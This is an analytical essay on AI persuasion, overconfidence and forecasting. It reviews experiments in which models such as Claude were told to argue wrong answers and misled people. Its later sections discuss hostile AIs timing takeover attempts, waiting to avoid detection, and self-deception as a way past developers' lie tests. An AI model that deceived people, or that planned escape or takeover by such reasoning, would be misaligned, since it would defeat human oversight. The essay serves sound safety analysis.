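Experienced persuaders deceive themselves as well. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign each debater a side at random 15 minutes before the debate. By the end of those 15 minutes, debaters rated factual statements that favoured their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments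 did not clearly reduce either gap, and neither did a tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy.

These effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory experiments. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received higher scores, as the theory predicts, but this may be because they knew more good arguments for that side. The most successful debaters changed their factual beliefs only about half as much as the others did. So even people don't seem to need much self-deception to be very persuasive.

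### Does a model need to believe what it argues?

A model that communicates in writing has no blush or shaky voice to hide, so it loses the best-known advantage of self-deception. Other advantages remain, because the speeches about Mark were also judged without anyone seeing the speaker. In another written task, Soldà (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance more, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

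In writing, belief probably helps people persuade by changing which arguments they think of and how firmly they state them. On request, a model can list only a product's strengths and state them firmly, then do the same for a rival product.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers each, and earned money for correct answers. For each question, a persuader chatted with them and argued for an assigned answer, knowing whether it was right. The table shows how often the quiz takers answered correctly.

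| Persuader | When it argued for the right answer | When it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz takers worked alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid people | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy almost twice as much as the paid human persuaders did. It had been told to mislead, so it probably didn't succeed because it sincerely believed those answers. DeepSeek v3, tested later, was about as persuasive as people overall and more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

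A statistical analysis attributed about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead over human persuaders to its greater use of emphatic words such as "completely" and "definitely". Claude also wrote more, about 70 words per question against the humans' 14. But DeepSeek used emphatic words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so strong wording alone is not enough. The human persuaders were ordinary participants in an online study, and a professional salesperson or barrister might have done better.

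People usually need some real confidence, or the skill to fake it, to sound confident, but a model can easily sound confident without any. Even if models have motivated beliefs, which nobody has established, they would gain little from them in a conversation like this one.

Self-deception might still help a model deceive its developers. They can read its written reasoning and measure its internal activity, and Gorbett and colleagues' classifiers could already tell from that activity how models judged claims. A test that compares what a model represents as true with what it writes could catch a deliberate lie, but not a falsehood that the model believes, much as a person who believes a falsehood may not blush when saying it. This is only an analogy, since none of the experiments described earlier in this section looked inside the models.

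### Misreading the audience

A persuader can have accurate beliefs about a subject and still fail because it misjudges the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, works out what its audience knows and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. In one game about AI policy, the persuader wanted proposal A and the target initially preferred C. If the target learned that A would speed up development and that C would make AI less safe, it switched to A. But if it also learned that B would speed up development and increase public trust, it chose B. The persuader therefore had to choose which facts to reveal, because telling the target everything or nothing failed.

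The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half the games, and had to ask or guess in the others. In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given what it had been told. It answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. People played the target in the second and third experiments, using values the researchers assigned in the second and their own values in the third.

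| Target | Persuader | Success when it had to find out the target's views | Success when it could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

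Against the program, o3 did no better than chance (about 10 per cent) when it had to find out the target's views. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed twice as many facts, often including ones that weakened its case. With human targets it asked even fewer questions but still did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's views.

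In the second experiment, people were easier for o3 to persuade than the program was because they cooperated, not because they were less rational. Given what they had heard, people almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the one the program would have chosen, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one. They volunteered what they cared about, which partly made up for o3's failure to ask. They could also go along with o3 when two proposals looked equally good, while the program stuck to its first choice.

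So the failure prevented persuasion when the target was uncooperative but did much less harm with people, though it may still have done some. In the third experiment, o3 succeeded more than twice as often when it could see the target's views, so a model that asked better questions might have persuaded many more people. But that comparison rests on 41 games, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. They had dropped more than half the games in that experiment because the target's first choice did not fit the values inferred from a survey.

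An AI might also overestimate how rational its audience is. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) reports that leading models of the time predicted that people choosing between gambles would follow the average payoffs more closely than they do. An AI campaigner that made this mistake might treat "saves 200 people" and "lets 400 die" as interchangeable descriptions of a health programme, although the wording had a large effect on Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. However, people also overestimate how rational others are, so the mistake may not put a model at a disadvantage against human rivals. A model can also copy effective wording from the advertisements and speeches in its training data, even if it can't correctly explain why the wording works. The experiment measured only predictions, so it is unknown whether the mistake makes models less persuasive.

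In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their opinion after each of its messages. About half of the participants shifted by an average of only 4 points out of 100. The others shifted by 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly drifted back.

Language models asked to play the human target did not reproduce this behaviour well. A language model judge scored real conversations 80 out of 100 for human-likeness and the imitations about 64. This measure is rough, but the problem could matter in practice, because a developer who trained a persuader on simulated listeners might teach it to persuade the simulation instead of people. The choice of simulation also changed which models looked most persuasive. The problem seems fixable, since a simulated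 listener that explicitly tracked its beliefs with a network of probabilities scored 81.

### Overrating one's own case

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, so their forecasts should average 50 per cent. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used this to measure overconfidence in 60 debates between ten language models. The models' private forecasts averaged 72.9 per cent at the start and rose to about 83 per cent by the last round. Even when models debated identical copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their forecasts rose to about 57 per cent.

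Human debaters tend to be overconfident too, as the competitions showed, but the models grew more overconfident while they were hearing the other side's case. The arguments a model has already written for its side may raise its forecasts, much as GPT-4o's own essay may have made its view of Vladimir Putin more favorable. The debaters misjudged their chances, but the forecasts don't show that this made their arguments any worse.

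An AI's irrationality might make no difference to how persuasive it is in a single speech. A lawyer who is certain of winning and one who privately expects to lose can read out the same closing statement. Misjudging the chances of winning does more harm when the persuader has to decide whether to accept a compromise.

Suppose two companies dispute a payment of D dollars, and each has an agent that estimates its own side's chance of winning in court, p₁ and p₂. Going to court costs them c₁ and c₂. A settlement looks better than court to both sides only if

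c₁ + c₂ > D × (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

If both agents correctly estimate a 50 per cent chance of winning, any legal costs make a settlement worthwhile. If both put their chances at 73 per cent, as the debating models did on average, and the payment is $100,000, they will settle only if court would cost them more than $46,000 in total. Otherwise they will go to court because at least one of them is overestimating its chances.

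People do something similar. Schwardmann and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which participants argued opposite sides of a fictitious trial. Those arguing for the plaintiff expected the judge to award about $14,500 more than those arguing for the defence did. Such self-serving views of the evidence make people less willing to compromise.

A negotiator that only pretends to be confident can hold out for a better offer and still recognise a good one, but one that has deceived itself into believing its own sales talk may turn the good offer down. The calculation assumes that models would carry their overconfidence from debates into negotiations, which the debate experiment did not test.

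### Giving in to the other side

A persuader can also fail by being persuaded. Sokol and colleagues talked models out of facts as basic as the capital of Spain, and models often give up correct answers when other agents disagree. A sales agent with the same weakness might start by defending its price and end up agreeing with the customer that the price is too high.

Self-persuasion may protect people from being persuaded by their opponents. The debaters reported more arguments for the opposing side after the debate than before, but they largely kept the beliefs that favored their own side. A model can get some of the same protection from instructions to keep arguing for an assigned answer whatever the listener says.

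The persuasion experiments don't show how well this protection holds. Claude's persuaders exchanged only two or three messages per question, and the quiz takers had no reason to try to change the model's mind. Sokol and colleagues did try hard to change their models' minds, but those models had no goal of their own to defend. A proper test would give a model something to sell and have skilled, well-paid people try to talk its price down over a long conversation. The damage would be the difference between the price the model was told to defend and the price it accepted.

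### One message or a long campaign

A good advertisement works whether or not its author expected it to, so someone who sends a single advertisement needs to know very little about how persuasive it is. And if an organisation has a model write a thousand versions and keeps the ones that sell, a few misjudgements by the model do no lasting harm.

In a campaign lasting weeks, the persuader also has to notice when people stop believing it. Early signs of this appeared within ten quiz questions. Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the last question. The human persuaders did not become less effective.

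Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. Quiz takers who remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later followed its advice on 60.5 per cent of questions, down from 72.6. When the persuader was a person, the same experience made almost no difference. Claude's style may also have become tiresome, since both models repeated the same rhetorical devices much more than people did. Very confident wording may therefore make a speaker more persuasive at first, but less persuasive once listeners have caught the speaker being confidently wrong.

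Nobody asked Claude how well it was doing, so none of this shows that it misjudged its own success. But such a misjudgement would matter, because a persuader that noticed its listeners' growing doubts could soften its claims, admit a mistake or save its influence for the most important questions, while one that was sure it was winning would carry on as before. Agents often fail to recognise that their programming work has gone wrong, and a polite listener may show even fewer signs of failure than a broken program does. The people who shifted early in their conversations with GPT-5 and then drifted back would also mislead a persuader that judged its success too soon.

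The most influential AI may be one that people trust rather than one that argues especially well. An assistant that has given a minister good advice for a year, and also summarises the minister's documents, can change a decision with a single sentence. This influence depends on a record of being right, so errors of judgement would slowly weaken it if somebody noticed them. But an assistant that was usually accurate could get away with a few deliberate falsehoods. Quiz experiments with strangers provide almost no evidence about this kind of influence.

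The models in these experiments are also at least one generation old, and newer ones may ask better questions or judge their chances more accurately. Researchers could test whether self-knowledge matters by having copies of a current model run long persuasion campaigns, regularly asking each copy how many people it has convinced, and giving only half of them the true figure. If the informed copies persuaded many more people, the others' misjudgement would have been holding them back.

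In many real campaigns, the organisers can count donations, sales or votes and pass the results to the model, which then relies less on its own estimate of its success. Overconfidence would do the most damage when there are no results to count until the end, as in a negotiation where the other side has good reason to hide how close it is to agreeing.

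## Could it spoil an AI's plans, and would that make AI safer?

Overconfidence may make a negotiator lose one deal, but it can do more damage to a long plan, because small errors in judging each step multiply into a large error about the whole plan.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent. An agent believes that each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, but the true chance is 90 per cent. For the whole plan,

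expected success = 0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent, and real success = 0.90¹⁰ = 35 per cent

The agent is 5 points too confident about each step and 25 points too confident about the plan. This overconfidence matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent could instead take a safe option worth 45 per cent of what the plan would bring if it succeeded. The safe option is better, but the agent will choose the plan. If the safe option were worth 20 or 70 per cent, the agent would choose correctly.

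Feedback between steps can repair much of the damage. If the agent notices a share d of its failed steps and can try each of those once more, a step succeeds with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × d × 0.9

An agent that detects every failure gets 99 per cent of its steps right, and its plan works 90 per cent of the time, more often than it predicted. If it detects only half of its failures, the plan works 57 per cent of the time.

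Retrying works only if failures show up quickly and the agent has the resources to try again and can undo the damage from the first attempt. A failed software test usually meets these conditions, but an email to the wrong customer does not. The formula also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the first failed because the agent misunderstood a customer's computer system, the second will probably fail too.

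Feedback can also correct the agent's beliefs, but slowly when the error is small. Suppose the agent starts out thinking its true success rate is equally likely to be 95 or 90 per cent. If the truth is 90, it needs about 145 steps before the evidence favours 90 by 20 to 1. If it is choosing between 90 and 50 per cent, and the truth is 50, it needs about six. An agent can therefore discover gross overconfidence quickly and still keep the slight overconfidence that ruins long plans.

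### Attempts that come too early

The same arithmetic applies to plans that people would want to fail. Some AI safety researchers fear that an advanced AI could try to take control from people. It could not rehearse such a plan, and it might be excellent at persuasion, where it sees results every day, but poor at predicting a war. So an AI may wrongly believe that it can take control, and try and fail in public, before any AI is able to succeed. Researchers call this a warning shot, because it alerts people to a danger while they can still act.

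In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) names this idea after a player in a staged video of an online game who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everybody killed. The post imagines 1,000 hostile AIs, each secretly estimating how many years it must prepare to have a good chance of winning. The right answer is ten years, and the AIs' guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two, so most are roughly right. But the AI with the lowest guess attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, the first attack usually comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three, it has a reasonable chance of coming on time.

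In another simulation, developers release AIs one after another over five years, and the newer ones need less preparation and make smaller errors. The typical first attack comes after 1.7 years, from an AI that needed another 7.6 years of preparation. But when titotal spread the releases over 50 years and made the earliest AIs need a century of preparation, even the overconfident ones planned for so long that better AIs overtook them. Reducing that preparation time to 70 years made the first attack premature again.

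The numbers are invented, and titotal warns against treating them as predictions. But they show that the first attempt can come from an AI that badly misjudges its chances, even when the average AI judges them correctly.

### One agent or a hundred

A simpler calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a plan has a 10 per cent chance of success. Each agent's estimate of that chance is off by a random amount, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20 points. An agent acts if its estimate is above 50 per cent, so it has to overestimate by 40 points, or two standard deviations. Then

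P(one agent acts) = 2.3 per cent

P(at least one of n agents acts) = 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is 11 per cent, and with 100 it is 90 per cent. Any agent that acts must have overestimated its chances, even though the agents are not overconfident on average, and its plan will fail nine times in ten. A single agent that reconsidered the plan 100 times, with a fresh error each time, would also have a 90 per cent chance of acting at some point.

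If agents were more cautious and acted only on estimates above 90 per cent, rather than 50, the chance that at least one of 100 would act would fall from 90 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Halving the typical error to 10 points while keeping the threshold at 50 per cent would have the same effect.

Both this calculation and titotal's simulations assume that the AIs make independent errors, but copies of one model share their weights and many of their mistakes. The table shows what happens to 100 agents as the correlation between their errors rises.

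| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one agent acts | Average number acting, when any do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 22 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 100 |

In every row, an average of 2.3 agents in 100 act, but the more correlated their errors are, the more those attempts happen together. If the errors are identical, nearly always no copy acts, but on rare occasions all 100 act at once. A hundred simultaneous attempts could be much harder to stop than one, which would raise the plan's chance of success above 10 per cent. Shared errors therefore make an early warning less likely and make the first attempt more likely to involve many agents. Real copies fall somewhere between independent and identical errors, since copies that write out separate reasoning can reach different estimates.

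### Would an AI wait, and would people notice?

Critics of the warning-shot argument expect capable AIs to hold back or correct themselves. An AI that knows its estimates are unreliable can discount them. Suppose the true chances of such plans average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI's estimates err by 20 points as before. When it arrives at an estimate of 50 per cent, it should reduce this to roughly

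10 + (50 − 10) × 10² / (10² + 20²) = 18 per cent

and leave the plan alone. An AI that did not learn to do this would also lose money in markets and fail at ordinary projects, so its developers would probably retrain or replace it before it was strong enough to attempt anything larger. On this view, few AIs would ever be both strong enough to frighten people and weak enough to fail, and an AI in that position would realise it and wait.

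titotal replies that a hostile AI can't wait forever. People may discover its plans, or a rival AI with different goals may act first. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose, so it may accept poor odds. This is a good reason to expect early attempts, but it has nothing to do with irrationality, because an AI could correctly estimate its chances at 1 per cent and still try. One failed attempt might also prompt other hidden AIs to act before people tightened security.

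The two sides mostly disagree about whether every AI would be careful. If there are many independent hostile AIs, only one has to be careless for there to be an attempt. If hostile AIs are rare, or nearly all of them are copies of one careful model, there may be no attempt until one of them could succeed.

A failed attempt also has to change people's minds. titotal expects a strong reaction, citing tighter airport security after the 11 September 2001 attacks and the decades in which the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power. COVID-19 is a less encouraging precedent, since it killed millions of people and it is far from clear that governments are now ready for a worse pandemic. A laughably bad attempt might even reassure people. titotal thinks a series of steadily stronger attacks would be hard to ignore, but developers might fix each clumsy failure as it appeared and be left with AIs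 patient enough to avoid clumsy attempts.

### Mistakes made in good faith

An AI could cause a disaster without being hostile. In one of titotal's examples, an AI that handles deliveries misreads a label and sends a deadly strain of smallpox to a food laboratory. Other people in AI safety worry about a larger mistake, in which an AI helps build a much more powerful AI, or some other dangerous technology, while wrongly believing that its safety measures work.

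Overconfidence is more dangerous in a well-meaning AI than in one attempting a takeover. People would resist a takeover, so an AI that overrated its chances would probably lose. But they would help a well-meaning AI carry out its plan, and might not discover its mistake until the damage was done. A test for deception wouldn't catch the mistake either, because the AI would sincerely believe the plan was sound.

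The selection argument is also a reason for alarm. Suppose 100 organisations each ask an AI whether a dangerous new technology is safe, and any one of them can release it. If each AI has a 2.3 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, and their errors are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one AI will approve it. Requiring a second AI's approval would help less if both AIs tended to make the same mistakes.

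Sceptics reply that general overconfidence is one of the easiest faults to notice and correct. An AI that is right half the time when it claims 90 per cent confidence will have strong evidence of the problem after about six attempts, and can then lower its confidence. An AI that couldn't learn this would also be bad at research, because it would keep putting effort into approaches that don't work. Building a more powerful AI takes a long series of good decisions about what to try next, so an AI that could do it would probably already have learned to correct its overconfidence.

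A capable AI could stay overconfident about the most important questions, because correcting overconfidence depends on feedback, and feedback about those questions can be hard to get or arrive too late. The many very successful people who are badly calibrated are weaker evidence for this, since success often goes to people who took a foolish risk and were lucky. An AI can find out in minutes whether its code runs, but it may not be able to find out whether its successor will remain safe until the successor is powerful enough to do harm. It could then be overconfident only about work that it can't check. Lowering its confidence everywhere by the same amount would make it too timid about the work it can check, and might still leave it overconfident about the rest.

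Developers might also fail to make an easy correction. A well-calibrated AI could conclude that nobody can safely build its successor yet, and a company racing its competitors might not want to hear that. In the worst case, the company would retrain the AI until it agreed to go ahead.

The sceptics are probably right about overconfidence that affects everything an AI does. Their argument is much weaker for overconfidence limited to questions without feedback, which include decisions where a single mistake could be decisive. So overconfidence is a poor safeguard. It protects people from a hostile AI only if the AI acts too early, fails without doing terrible harm and gives a warning that people heed. Overconfidence can also make a well-meaning AI dangerous, even if none of those conditions are met.

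### How well can AI systems forecast?

This debate would matter less if AI systems could learn to judge uncertain outcomes accurately, and in forecasting contests they now do. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, in which people and programs estimate the probabilities of future events. No AI had won the cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

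Metaculus, the website that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 they trailed by only 0.26 points, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The change was fast enough that in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, revised his view of a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a different test, which compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

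A statistical tie does not prove the teams are equally good. In the spring round, the bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points, with an uncertainty range from a deficit of 4.87 to a lead of 2.37. Metaculus compared them on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

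These contests measure accuracy, which depends on knowledge as well as calibration. But the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a badly overconfident team would have been very unlikely to tie with professionals. AI systems can therefore be well calibrated, at least on questions like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems from forecasting companies, and puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. According to its maker, the bot that won the spring round ran several kinds of news search before each forecast and combined the results of several runs. Combining more bots did not always help, though, as Wilson found that in the summer a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the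 ten best did.

### Forecasting the world and forecasting yourself

An agent that assesses its own plan has to estimate what will happen if it takes a particular action. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

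Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Companies in trouble may be the most likely to cut prices, so price cuts could predict bankruptcy even if they help to prevent it. A company deciding whether to cut prices needs to know what the cut would cause, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Alexander describes how researchers at the institute get around this problem by using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome differs. This lets them measure how much worse AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, although a game is simpler than the real world.

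Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. This error is the opposite of overconfidence, but it shows that forecasters who do well on most subjects can still misjudge what AI can do, and an agent needs to make a similar judgement about itself.

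On a Metaculus question about bots' own standing in a forecasting cup, professionals gave what eventually happened a 0.7 per cent chance, and bots gave it 81 per cent. The bots had failed to find their current ranks and were relying on general optimism about AI. The professionals knew that two of the bots ranked 277th and 299th, and gave those ranks too much weight. A correct forecast can therefore come from the same optimism that would make an agent overrate a bad plan.

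The programming agents greatly overestimated their own success, but this doesn't settle whether forecasting skill carries over to an agent's own plans. They were older models without the specialised tools of the best forecasters, so they may have lacked forecasting skill. Even an agent that forecasts elections well might overestimate its own success if it learned mainly from successful attempts.

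A direct test would ask one current system to forecast public events, the results of another agent's plans, and the results of its own plans. If it did well on the first two and badly on the third, its problem would be judging its own plans. Researchers could then show it how often its past plans had worked. If that fixed its forecasts, the cause was the lack of a track record, which a developer can easily supply for routine work.

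Nobody can supply such a record of known outcomes for a first attempt to seize power or to build a far more capable successor. Better forecasting might still lead a hostile AI to wait, which would remove some of the early warnings that titotal expects. It might also lead a well-meaning AI to admit that it can't vouch for its successor's design. Success on hundreds of questions with known outcomes is weak evidence that an AI would get either of those judgements right.
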